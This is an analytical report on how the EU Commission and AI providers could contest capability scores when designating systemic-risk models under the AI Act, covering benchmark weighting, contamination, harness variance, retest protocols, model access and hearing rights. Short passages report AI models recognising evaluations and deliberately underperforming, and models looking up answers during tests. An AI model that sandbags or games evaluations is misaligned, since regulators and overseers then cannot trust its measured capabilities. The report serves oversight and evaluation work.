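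The weights are open to a more technical objection. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied principal component analysis to thousands of models' results on reasoning tasks. The first component always explained at least 73% of the variation. It also rose with the number of parameters, which accounted for about 53% of the differences between models in a typical analysis. Kearns concludes that the component is largely a proxy for size and proposes an alternative that treats size and capability separately.

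The Commission could reply that, although Kearns's alternative predicted results on tasks left out of the analysis more accurately in 12 of 19 cases, the average improvement was not statistically significant. It could also reply that if larger models are generally more capable, any good measure of capability will rise with size. The objection is stronger if the Commission cites both the combined score and the number of parameters, which is a separate criterion in Annex XIII, because the provider could then argue that the Commission has counted much of the same evidence twice.

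Errors in the data can distort the weights too. In the worked example, DeepSeek-R1 scored −2.66, far below its predecessor DeepSeek-V3 at 1.83, because it repeatedly ran out of tokens before answering. Llama-2-7b supposedly solved 73% of the hardest mathematics problems but only 8% of the MMLU-Pro questions. Such results affect the averages and weights for every other model. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge many known failures and call the example a proof of concept, so these errors do not refute the method, but they show why a provider should ask for the data on all the models, not just its own.

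### The choice of reference model

The choice of reference model affects the result far more than sampling error does. In the worked example, o1-preview scored 2.79. If the Commission chose it instead of GPT-4o as the reference model, the borderline model would be 13 standard errors below the threshold, and only two of the 33 models, rather than nine, would have high-impact capabilities.

A designation that relied on a model matching GPT-4o would be very hard to defend today. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best models' scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, just before GPT-4o came out. A model that only matches GPT-4o is therefore a long way from "the most advanced", and its provider would have good reason to challenge the designation.

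Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the threshold every six months, which would keep it current but would not settle where to set it. They propose that the threshold separate the least capable model in the most advanced group from the most capable model outside it. The Commission would therefore have to know which models belong to the group before it could set the threshold. The formula ranks models but cannot determine how many of them count as the most advanced.

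The Commission can answer that any relative standard requires some judgment and that the researchers deliberately leave the choice of reference model to the authority. That answer is reasonable if the Commission chooses the model in advance, gives reasons and applies the same choice to every provider, but much less persuasive if it chooses the model while considering a particular company's result.

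### Contamination and wrong labels

Contamination occurs when a model is trained on test questions and can then answer them from memory. All four benchmarks in the worked example are public, so their questions can easily end up in training data. The borderline model answered 95 of the 198 GPQA-diamond questions correctly. If it had memorised eight of those answers, its success rate on the other 190 questions would be 45.8% and its combined score would fall to 0.98, just below the threshold.

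A provider might hesitate to make this argument because it would have to admit that its own training data contained the test. It is also the party best able to prove this, by searching that data. The Commission could reply that GPT-4o may have been trained on the same questions, in which case both scores are too high and the comparison might still be fair. But the two companies' training data may not contain the same leaked questions.

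Secret questions are a better way to address contamination. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers cannot access. Hobbhahn and colleagues also allow for hidden test sets. If a model scores 48% on the public questions and 47% on equally hard secret ones, the argument that contamination inflated its score largely fails. However, a provider will find it harder to check secret questions for mistakes, which are common in benchmarks.

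About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, contain errors, according to Understanding AI. A model can hardly score much above 93% without cheating, because it would have to give the wrong answers in the answer key. The Commission can reply that wrong labels make little difference to a comparison because they usually lower every model's score, which is broadly right, although strong models lose more points. If 5% of the labels on a benchmark are wrong, a model that really answers 90% of the questions correctly scores about 86%, and one that answers 48% correctly scores about 46%. The gap shrinks from 42 points to 40, which makes the weaker model look slightly closer to the frontier.

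A provider should therefore identify the specific questions that are faulty and recalculate both models' scores without them. NIST's statistical models can help, because they estimate how hard each question is for AI systems and so point to suspicious ones. On GPQA-diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models tested. In a case as close as the borderline model's, correcting a few answers could reverse the result.

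### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Understanding AI uses MMLU as an example, on which GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Companies have since stopped reporting the score. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought in 2025 that HumanEval might no longer distinguish between frontier models, and by late 2026 the other three benchmarks in their example had also become too easy.

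When a test is saturated, meaning that many models score near the maximum, weaker models appear to match stronger ones. Two models that both score 97% on HumanEval may differ greatly on tasks that take a programmer a week. A provider whose model matches the leaders on an old test can fairly object that the test could not have shown a difference between them.

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose retiring a benchmark once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the highest possible score. The rule reacts late. In the worked example, the three best HumanEval scores were 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%, so the benchmark would have stayed in use even though models had little room left to improve on it. Wrong labels may also put the highest possible score below 100%, though the proposal would let the regulator lower the maximum to account for this.

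Newer methods can connect old and new benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing, to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale. A model's score can be estimated from any subset of the benchmarks, according to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The Commission could then add harder tests without retesting every older model. Epoch AI also publishes intervals with its estimates, such as 151.5 to 158.4 for Gemini 3 Pro's estimate of 154.0. Connecting benchmarks in this way is a good reply to the saturation argument, although a single scale again assumes that one general ability explains most of the results.

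Developers have also discussed measures that do not use benchmarks. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which developers also extrapolate in scaling analyses. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss also does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, so a regulator that relied on it could miss much of what a finished model can do.

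### From a score to systemic risk

Even an accurate score might not measure what matters under the AI Act. This is a question of construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so success does not show that a model can handle large numbers. Of the 445 articles they reviewed, 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

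A provider could argue that exam questions and short programs are weak evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid. Hobbhahn and colleagues do not claim otherwise, since they assess only high-impact capabilities and leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models as posing systemic risk.

The Commission's reply is mainly legal. The wording favours the reading that a model with high-impact capabilities counts as a systemic-risk model without separate proof of risk, which would make a test of general capability the right measure. The Commission can also combine the score with other Annex XIII criteria, such as autonomy and access to tools. If the courts accept the legal argument, a provider gains little by arguing that a science test does not measure danger. The provider would do better to argue that the test does not measure capability,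 for instance because the model answers exam questions well but cannot complete long tasks.

The Commission could test that claim directly, but realistic tasks are expensive, so evaluators use few of them. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest using 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-verified, in which models fix problems in real software. If a model solves half of them, its score has a standard error of about seven percentage points, twice as large as on GPQA-diamond. Qiu found that scores on 40 randomly chosen SWE-Bench tasks typically varied by 7.1 points, and by 9.0 if the tasks came from only two software projects.

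The evidence closest to real use is thus often the least precise. A pass or fail result also gives very little information about an attempt that may have taken hours. Wang suggests that evaluators who use small sets of hard problems will need to get more information from each one. The Commission could do this by examining how far the model got and why it failed.

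## Reproducing a disputed evaluation

In the invented dispute, the company measured a score of 58% and the regulator 77% on the same programming tasks. The two sides need to find out why the scores differ before they can argue about what the scores prove.

A rerun uses the same model, questions and settings. If the result is about the same, the original tester reported the score correctly, though the score may still be a poor measure of capability. A different test of the same ability checks the conclusion drawn from the score. If the company's model also trails the leaders on programming tasks that neither side has used before, it is more likely to be behind the frontier, whatever caused the gap between 58% and 77%.

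A rerun can confirm a score even when results from another test contradict the conclusion drawn from it, as happened when the US government tested a Chinese model in 2026. A provider that thinks the Commission got a score wrong should therefore ask for a rerun. If it accepts the score but thinks the benchmark overstates its model's capabilities, it should present results from another test.

### Why scores for the same model differ

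Several groups have measured how much a score changes when one part of a test changes. Epoch AI compared prompts, harnesses and the companies that host models. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five models on six kinds of inference software, the programs that execute a trained model. Anthropic varied the computing resources of its test machines for *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, and Cursor, which makes programming software, blocked ways for models to find the answers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates models for the US government, tested the effect of a developer's own prompt in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

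| What changed | Test | Effect on the score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature | GPQA-diamond, with an open OpenAI model | Averages from 74% to 80%, not statistically significant | Epoch AI |
| Use of the developer's own prompt | Three mathematics benchmarks, with GLM-5.2 | 5–10% lower without it | CAISI |
| Software that operates the model as an agent | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking | Epoch AI |
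| Programming interface used to reach the model | tau-bench, a simulated customer-service test | 23 points, by the developer MiniMax's own account | Epoch AI |
| Computing resources of the test machine | Terminal-Bench 2.0, tasks on a computer's command line | 6 points | *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* |
| Blocking ways to look up answers | SWE-bench Multilingual | Under 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6, 9.1 for Opus 4.8 Max | Cursor |
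| Inference software | GSM8K, school mathematics | From 0.1 to 16.6 points, depending on the model | Pape and colleagues |

These effects vary, so a lawyer cannot correct a score by subtracting a fixed amount. The agent software has the largest effect, and Epoch AI found that effect especially large for weaker models. A regulator using better agent software may therefore raise a middling model's score more than the leading models' scores.

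Testers can also use the same name for different versions of a model. Developers often serve a compressed version, which stores each weight in fewer bits, and CAISI chose the compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to offer that one to its users. Hosting companies also introduce errors. When Epoch AI ran open models through several hosts, some cut answers short or rejected requests, and Epoch AI counted those errors as wrong answers. One host never received the correct setting for how long a model should reason, so the model scored the same at all three reasoning levels.

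A token budget limits how much text a model can process before it has to stop. CAISI attributes the relatively low scores it measured on SWE-bench Verified partly to its token budget. The number of attempts can matter even more. A model that solves a task 30% of the time has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of solving it at least once in three attempts.

The grader may be a program that checks for the right letter, a set of software tests or another AI model. Epoch AI warns that the choice of grading model can have a sizable effect. Testers also need a rule for missing results. OpenAI ran o3 on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of technical problems. A model that solves 70% of 477 tasks would score 67% if the other 23 counted as failures.

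Even with identical harnesses, scores vary because models usually choose their words partly at random. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most probable next token, but its answers can still vary because computers round numbers, and a rounded sum can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if the computer adds from left to right, and to 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. Different chips and programs may add in different orders. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then be different.

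*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured accuracy under 12 hardware and software configurations for this reason, and warns that users often can't control such factors. But rounding is probably not the main cause of the largest figure in the table, the 16.6-point spread. Pape and colleagues used a temperature of zero and the same hardware throughout. The model with that spread scored 61.9% on Ollama and between 73.5% and 78.5% on the other five programs. The researchers trace part of the variation to default settings, which a tester can correct.

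Smaller differences were still common. On GPQA-diamond, each model's highest and lowest scores across the programs differed by 3.5 to 8.6 points, and one program reversed the ranking of two closely matched models. All five models were small, with at most 30 billion parameters, so the effects on frontier models may differ.

The test machine can affect results too. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic tried six levels of computing resources. Increasing resources up to three times the specified amount mostly prevented accidental failures, while going beyond that helped the model solve additional tasks. The makers of Terminal-Bench have since recalibrated its time, processor and memory limits and fixed or removed some tasks, so two "Terminal-Bench" scores may come from different versions of the test.

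A provider can't explain away every unwelcome score like this, though. Epoch AI compared the GPQA scores that developers reported with those from its own runs, and most agreed closely. On a simple question test, a ten-point gap suggests that somebody made a mistake or used unusual settings. When a model is tested as an agent, the harness alone could produce a gap that large.

### Public disagreements and a joint test

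In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* that Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released model in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%.

Several conditions had changed at once. OpenAI had let the model use an unusually large amount of computation to answer. It may also have used an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. According to a press report on BusinessGhana, the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early version of o3, said the released version was a different model that used less computation. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use.

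The choice of problems can't account for the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. Even if all 180 were among the 290 and the model failed the other 110, it would still score 15.5%. Someone would have to run the December version under the April conditions to separate the remaining causes, but outsiders have no access to that version.

OpenAI also had a closer connection to the benchmark than an ordinary test-taker. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 questions and had the solutions to all but 50. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on this material, but a regulator would have to rule that out before relying on the result.

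The disagreement over DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was about the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own data, the model was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI did not dispute DeepSeek's score on GPQA-diamond, which it had reproduced by running the model on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommended.

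CAISI published results on nine benchmarks. On the six that cover software repair, science and mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Pro averages 87.8% and Opus 4.6 averages 87.2%. On the other three, which cover abstract reasoning, hacking and translating software into other programming languages, DeepSeek V4 Pro averages 40.7% and Opus 4.6 averages 56.3%. So whether DeepSeek V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6 depends on how much weight those three benchmarks receive.

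CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, which is a good answer to the suspicion that it chose tests the Chinese model does badly on. But two of the three are not public, so DeepSeek can't easily check them for mistakes. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from only some of the tasks.

A similar difference appeared in July over Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The company placed the model's programming ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight (publicly downloadable) model for coding, but found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's secret software test. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the leading US models that lacked some of the public versions' safeguards. A comparison under the AI Act would need a clear rule on which versions to test, because removing safeguards can raise the leaders' scores and make it easier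 for another provider to show that its model trails them.

National institutes can also test a model together, as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI did in July with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that involve exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 24%. About two weeks earlier, CAISI alone reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, with an error of 0.9 points. A change in budget or settings could explain the difference, but outsiders can't tell without the logs.

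The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most successful models in earlier tests had completed it in six and seven. A regulator that counts any success would therefore rate Kimi K3 as equal to the leading models, even though its average is far lower. A repeat of the test might also produce no successes, since a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row.

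Joint testing prevents two institutes from publishing contradictory scores for the same model. However, it does not provide two independent confirmations, because an error in the shared setup would affect the one result they both publish.

### A retest protocol

Regulation 2026/1755, the implementing regulation on evaluations, doesn't prescribe how to resolve conflicting scores. The parties could agree on the following order, which begins with the cheapest steps:

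1. The provider freezes the model version. It stores the exact weights, system prompt and safeguards, and both sides record a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. If the model is available only online, the provider keeps that version running until the dispute ends.
2. The two sides exchange their test harnesses and complete logs, including failed and discarded runs.
3. Each side reruns the other's test without changing anything.
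4. They change one factor at a time, and then test the most important factors in combination.
5. A neutral tester examines whatever the parties still can't explain.

The logs may settle the dispute without a rerun, for example if they show that the company's harness counted hundreds of timeouts as wrong answers. Otherwise, the two sides should agree before the rerun how close the scores need to be. They could run each harness five times to see how much the scores vary by chance. If the company's runs range from 56% to 60%, a regulator's score of 59% with the same harness would confirm the result, but a score of 66% would not.

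If both original scores can be reproduced, the difference must come from the harness, so the parties test each combination of code execution and number of attempts. They also test the best competing model, because the legal standard is relative.

| Conditions | Company's model | Best other model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code execution, one attempt | 58% | 80% | 22 points |
| No code execution, several attempts | 61% | 83% | 22 points |
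| Code execution, one attempt | 69% | 89% | 20 points |
| Code execution, several attempts | 77% | 93% | 16 points |

From the company's starting point, allowing several attempts adds three points and allowing code execution adds 11. Together they add 19, five more than the sum, because a model that can run its code can check which attempt works. Changing one factor at a time would have left those five points unexplained. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) studies such combined effects among inference software, models and benchmarks.

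The regulator's score of 77% for the company's model seemed close to the best model's 80% only because the 80% came from the company's more restrictive harness. With the regulator's tools and number of attempts, the best model scores 93%. The company had underestimated its model but was right that it trails the leaders. The Commission would still have to decide whether a 16-point gap is large enough.

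A neutral tester should receive the frozen model and a written list of the remaining differences, and should publish its method before it sees the results. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but an expert chosen and instructed by one side is not fully neutral. The qualifications of outside evaluators were still under discussion in mid-2026. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the AI Office sought advice on requirements for those who assess models under the code of practice.

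The whole protocol could take weeks, which is too long for a provider with two weeks to notify, but the Commission has no deadline for its decision and can wait for the results. It could also prevent many disputes by publishing the harness in advance. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator could provide one implementation of all the benchmarks in a common framework such as Inspect, which CAISI already uses for its agent tests.

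### Records to keep

Without records of how each test was run, even a good-faith difference between results can go unexplained. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and measured 55%, with an error of three points. Epoch suspected that different settings caused the gap, but noted that testers often don't report the prompt and temperature, which makes the exact cause hard to find. Pape and colleagues examined 35,000 machine-learning publications and found that researchers rarely reported their inference software either.

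For the protocol to work, both the provider and the Commission must keep:

- the harness code, with all prompts, tools, sampling settings, token and time limits, and the number of attempts;
- a full transcript of each attempt, with errors and timeouts, including runs that the tester later discarded;
- the hardware and inference software, with their versions and settings, as far as the tester knows them;
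- the grader's version and instructions, any corrections by hand, and the treatment of missing results.

The provider must also keep every model version it tested or released, along with each version's hash, safeguards and dates of use. It must keep its unpublished evaluations too, because a company may submit only its lowest score.

The Commission must record when and why it chose the benchmarks and comparison models. It should also keep the questions and answer key, the version identifier that came with each response, and a description of any change it made to the model.

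### Model access and logging

Article 2 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the Commission much deeper access than a customer has. The Commission can request source code, model weights and access to the infrastructure that runs the model. It can inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction, and its access may extend to everything the provider's employees can use. The access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, and the Commission's decision must specify the technical means and conditions.

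For a retest, this access lets the Commission confirm that it has the right weights, check the default settings and run the model without safeguards. The Commission can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, which should prevent a slow connection from producing false failures. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) supported such access in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* because tests through an ordinary programming interface can miss important risks. Uuk cited the evaluation group METR, which had warned that its test of o3 would not reliably detect whether the model was deliberately underperforming.

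CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, called the access in the draft disproportionate and wanted the Commission to use a programming interface first. This objection is reasonable for an ordinary benchmark. If the provider freezes the model version and discloses the settings, the Commission can often reproduce a score without handling the weights, whose theft could do far more harm than a wrong score. But the Commission needs deeper access if the provider's answers don't match the logs, or if it suspects that the online version differs from the stored one.

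CCIA Europe also pointed out that Article 92 of the Act permits evaluations to check compliance when other information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. Designation is not listed as a purpose. A provider below the compute threshold could therefore dispute whether the Commission may demand access just to decide whether to designate the model. The Commission could answer that it can't investigate systemic risks without finding out whether a model has them.

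The power over logs is more troublesome. Under Article 2(3), the Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could track or record its access, "to the extent necessary" for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that can watch the test learns the questions and could train the model on them. It could also change the model's behaviour during the test, which is why Uuk supported the power.

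In response to the March 2026 draft, CCIA Europe asked the Commission to delete the power to have logs switched off during an evaluation. It argued that switching off logs conflicts with the cybersecurity duty in Article 55 and possibly with other laws, such as those on data protection. It proposed confidentiality commitments and controlled evaluation environments instead, which would protect the test while logging continued. The final text keeps the power but limits it with the words "to the extent necessary".

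That limit helps, but the provider can still lose the evidence it needs to reproduce a score. Without logs, the company in the invented dispute couldn't tell whether the regulator gave the model three attempts or 30, or how many requests failed. It would depend entirely on the Commission's records, and Article 2 doesn't require the Commission to keep any. Logs also help detect an intruder who has stolen the Commission's login details, which is a serious danger when those details give access to the weights.

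Test integrity requires that the provider can't read the questions during the evaluation, or afterwards if the Commission wants to reuse them. The provider's system could still keep a record by writing an encrypted log that only the Commission or a neutral third party can open. After the test, the provider could receive the settings, times, token counts and error messages, while an outside expert checks the secret questions. A provider that offers such a system has a strong argument that disabling the log is unnecessary. If the Commission still insists, it should at least keep an equally complete log itself. The rules on access to the file determine how much of that evidence the provider may see.

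### Whose result should prevail

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the authority's score should take precedence if the authority uses the methods the provider claims to have used and gets a substantially better score than the provider did. They intend this to deter providers from deliberately testing their models badly.

The rule is sensible because a high score is stronger evidence of what a model can do than a low one. A model that solves a task without cheating has shown it can do it, whereas a failure may only reflect a poor prompt or a small budget. Models may also recognise tests and underperform on them. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had almost caught up with American ones in recognising evaluations.

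Still, "substantially better" needs a definition. If scores vary by about two points between runs, the best of ten runs will typically be about three points above the average. An authority that reported only its best run could then claim an improvement that came from luck. It should compare the averages of all valid runs and agree with the provider in advance what difference counts as substantial. A higher score should also lose its priority if the model found the answers online or the grader made mistakes. Opus 4.8 Max lost 9.1 points in Cursor's stricter test, which shows how much this can matter.

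The proposed rule doesn't cover the invented dispute, because the regulator changed the method. The regulator's 77% is good evidence of what the model can do with tools, and Annex XIII requires the Commission to consider tools. But it can't replace the 58% in a comparison with other models that had no tools. For ranking models, Hobbhahn and colleagues require only a reasonable set of tools for running commands, executing Python code and editing files, not the best possible agent software. Epoch AI likewise recommends standard software for comparing models and leading products for finding out how capable the best models are.

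A relative standard compares a model with the leading models, so the fairest main result comes from a common harness that both sides can inspect. The Commission could also test each model with better tools, as long as it puts similar effort into each one. If it spends a month improving the disputed model's harness and an afternoon on the others, the disputed model will look closer to the leaders than it is.

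Sometimes the provider reports the higher score, as DeepSeek did. Companies want high scores to attract customers, but may prefer low ones when a regulator is deciding on systemic-risk status. If a provider advertises 75% and reports 58% to the Commission, the Commission can reasonably start from the advertised figure and ask for an explanation. There might be a good one, such as that the marketing test allowed many more attempts.

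A score should carry little weight, whichever side produced it, if the original tester can't reproduce it or its records are missing. This rule gives both sides a reason to keep good records. If both results are valid and well documented but still support different conclusions, testing can't settle the dispute, and the burden of proof decides the case.

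## The hearing, the file and the choice of experts

A provider can answer the Commission's evidence only if it sees that evidence before the decision and has time to study it. The EU's most detailed rules on this are in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which also governs the Commission's access to models. But its rules on hearings and files don't cover decisions on systemic-risk status.

Article 1 of the European Commission's regulation limits its scope to evaluations of models under Article 92 of the AI Act and proceedings that may end in a fine under Article 101. The Commission adopted the regulation under its rule-making powers in those two articles. The text never mentions Article 52, under which the Commission rejects rebuttals and designates models. A few of the regulation's general provisions are worded more broadly. Article 13, for example, lets a provider request an extension of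 any time limit that the Commission sets under the AI Act. A provider could cite it in a dispute about a model's status, although the limited scope in Article 1 weakens the argument.

If the Commission relies on an Article 92 evaluation to decide a model's status, the regulation's rules on experts apply to that evaluation. The rules on the hearing and the file apply only to fines. Oddly, a provider that faces a fine for failing to notify therefore has the full set of safeguards against the fine, while a provider that notified on time and lost its rebuttal does not have them.

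### Safeguards in a decision on status

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights is the main protection in decisions on status, and it binds the Commission even where a particular law does not repeat it. The Commission must let a person comment before it takes an individual measure that would harm them, give people access to their own file, and state reasons for its decisions.

Paragraph 36 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) applies these rights to rebuttals. The provider receives the draft decision letter, the reasons and, subject to confidentiality, access to the file. The guidelines have no equivalent paragraph on designation, so a provider facing designation has to rely on the Charter directly.

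People have relied on the Charter alone before. In 2022 the privacy organisation NOYB, representing a complainant named Ballmann, asked the European Data Protection Board, an EU body, for a hearing and access to the complete case file. According to Lexploria, the Board replied in November that its decisions were addressed only to national data protection authorities. It adopted a binding decision in December. LexisNexis reports that Ballmann sued over the refusal to disclose the papers behind that decision, relying on the Charter's right of access to the file, and that Meta joined the case on the Board's side. Ballmann won in the General Court in July 2025. An AI provider would be in a stronger position, because a decision on its model's status is addressed to the provider.

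The Charter sets no minimum time for comments, but the AI Act might. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the Act's provision applying Article 18 of an older product-safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), to providers of general-purpose AI models, with the necessary adjustments. Under Article 18, an authority must give a company at least ten working days to comment before it makes a decision. It must also state the exact grounds for the decision and tell the company how to challenge it and by when. In urgent cases the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

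It is unclear whether Article 94 covers decisions on status. Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* shows that it is in the section on supervision and enforcement, far from the rules on classification. Paragraph 36 of the guidelines doesn't mention it. The Commission could therefore treat it as a rule about enforcement measures only. But Article 18 covers "any measure, decision or order" under the EU's harmonised product laws, which include the AI Act. A designation also creates costly duties as soon as the Commission informs the provider. The provider probably has the better argument, and the Commission would lose little by allowing ten working days anyway.

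| Safeguard | Decision on systemic-risk status | Decision on a fine |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider receives first | A draft decision letter before the Commission rejects a rebuttal; no set format before a designation | Preliminary findings |
| Minimum time to reply | Ten working days if Article 94 applies; otherwise no fixed minimum | 21 days |
| Maximum length of the reply | None | 50 pages, plus annexes |
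| Access to the file | A right under the Charter, without a detailed procedure | A detailed procedure, with wider access for outside advisers |
| Reasons | Required | Required |

A draft decision letter is useful only if the provider can see how the Commission reached its conclusion. If the letter in the invented dispute reported a score of 77% without the number of attempts, the provider could not tell that the best competing model would score 93% under the same conditions. A fair letter would name the comparison models, describe the test harness and explain why the Commission gave the provider's own result less weight.

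The duty to state reasons in the final decision is less demanding. The General Court (2026) repeated the usual test in an unrelated dispute about access to documents. The reasons must be clear enough for the person concerned to understand the decision and for a court to review it, but they need not cover every relevant fact. The Commission would not have to answer every argument about every benchmark, but it would probably have to explain why a result that the provider relied on heavily did not change the outcome.

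### From preliminary findings to a fine

A fining case normally goes through five steps:

1. The Commission opens proceedings. It may already have requested documents or evaluated the model.
2. It sends the provider its preliminary findings.
3. The provider asks for access to the file, which is not available before this point.
4. The provider replies in writing and submits its evidence.
5. The Commission imposes a fine or closes the case by decision. It can reopen a closed case, for instance if it relied on misleading information or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

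The regulation provides only for a written hearing, and the Commission itself settles disputes about the file. In EU competition procedure, by contrast, companies can ask for an oral hearing, and a hearing officer outside the investigating team settles such disputes.

The provider has at least 21 days to reply. The March 2026 draft set a minimum of 14 days (CMS, *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings*, 2026), barely longer than the ten working days in Article 18. If the Commission sends its findings on Monday 1 March 2027, the 14 days and the ten working days both end on 15 March, and the 21 days end on 22 March.

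In its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), the trade association CCIA Europe asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases, citing the complexity of the technology and the usual practice in competition cases. Three weeks should be enough to answer a legal argument or find a mistake in a compute estimate. It is too short for a dispute about an agent test, because the provider may have to obtain the harness, repeat the Commission's runs and test several changes. The regulation also doesn't pause the deadline while the provider waits for the file.

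A provider in that position can request an extension before the deadline expires. The Commission will consider whether the provider has substantiated the request and whether a delay would harm the case. A list of the planned test runs, with the time each needs, would be more convincing than a general complaint about complexity. Asking early is important because the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. Filing on the last evening is risky because the Commission treats a digital submission as received only on the day it acknowledges receipt.

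The reply may not exceed 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, or roughly 39,000 words if every page is full. Annexes don't count toward the limit if they serve purely as evidence and are proportionate in number and length, so a provider can attach test logs but can't continue its argument there. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to be able to waive the limit for complex technical cases, but the final text includes no waiver. The limit is tolerable for most disputes about a model's capabilities, and it may help a provider by making it focus on the tests that matter.

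The Commission treats a submission as not received if it contains malware "or other threats". This rule could affect evidence about a model's hacking ability, which may include working attack code that the model wrote during a test. The Commission has to tell the sender about the problem and allow a correction, but a provider should agree on a safe format beforehand.

### Who may see the file

The leading models are part of the legal standard, so much of the important evidence may belong to competitors, whose test results and settings may be business secrets. The regulation therefore gives the provider's employees and its outside advisers different access to this evidence.

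| Who | What they can see in a fining case | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own staff | Documents mentioned in the preliminary findings | The Commission removes confidential information |
| Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts | In principle, the other documents on the file too, without redactions | They may not share the contents with the provider |
| Nobody on the provider's side | Internal documents and correspondence of the Commission, the scientific panel and other authorities | The Commission may disclose what it needs to prove a breach |

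The provider gives the Commission the names of its outside advisers in advance. The advisers may not be the provider's employees, and they must accept the Commission's terms. The Commission can restrict them to reading some documents on its premises. An adviser who takes a job with the provider or another company in the same markets during the investigation, or within three years of its end, must report it and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents.

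This arrangement protects competitors, but it keeps evidence from the people who know the model best. Suppose the file shows that the Commission gave a leading model a million tokens per task and the provider's model only 200,000. An outside expert would notice the difference but couldn't ask the provider's engineers how much a larger budget would help their model. Within a week of receiving access, the advisers can request a non-confidential version for the provider or access for more outside advisers. The Commission grants such requests only exceptionally, when it is indispensable for the provider's defence. Token budgets seem like good candidates for disclosure, because a provider cannot judge a comparison without them and they reveal little about how a competitor built its model.

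Even the outside advisers may not see everything. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold or redact a document if the harm to its owner from disclosure would outweigh the document's value to the defence. It can also decide at any time to provide redacted documents instead of full access, to avoid a disproportionate delay or administrative burden. The second exception is worrying because the evidence in a large technical case will almost always be burdensome to process.

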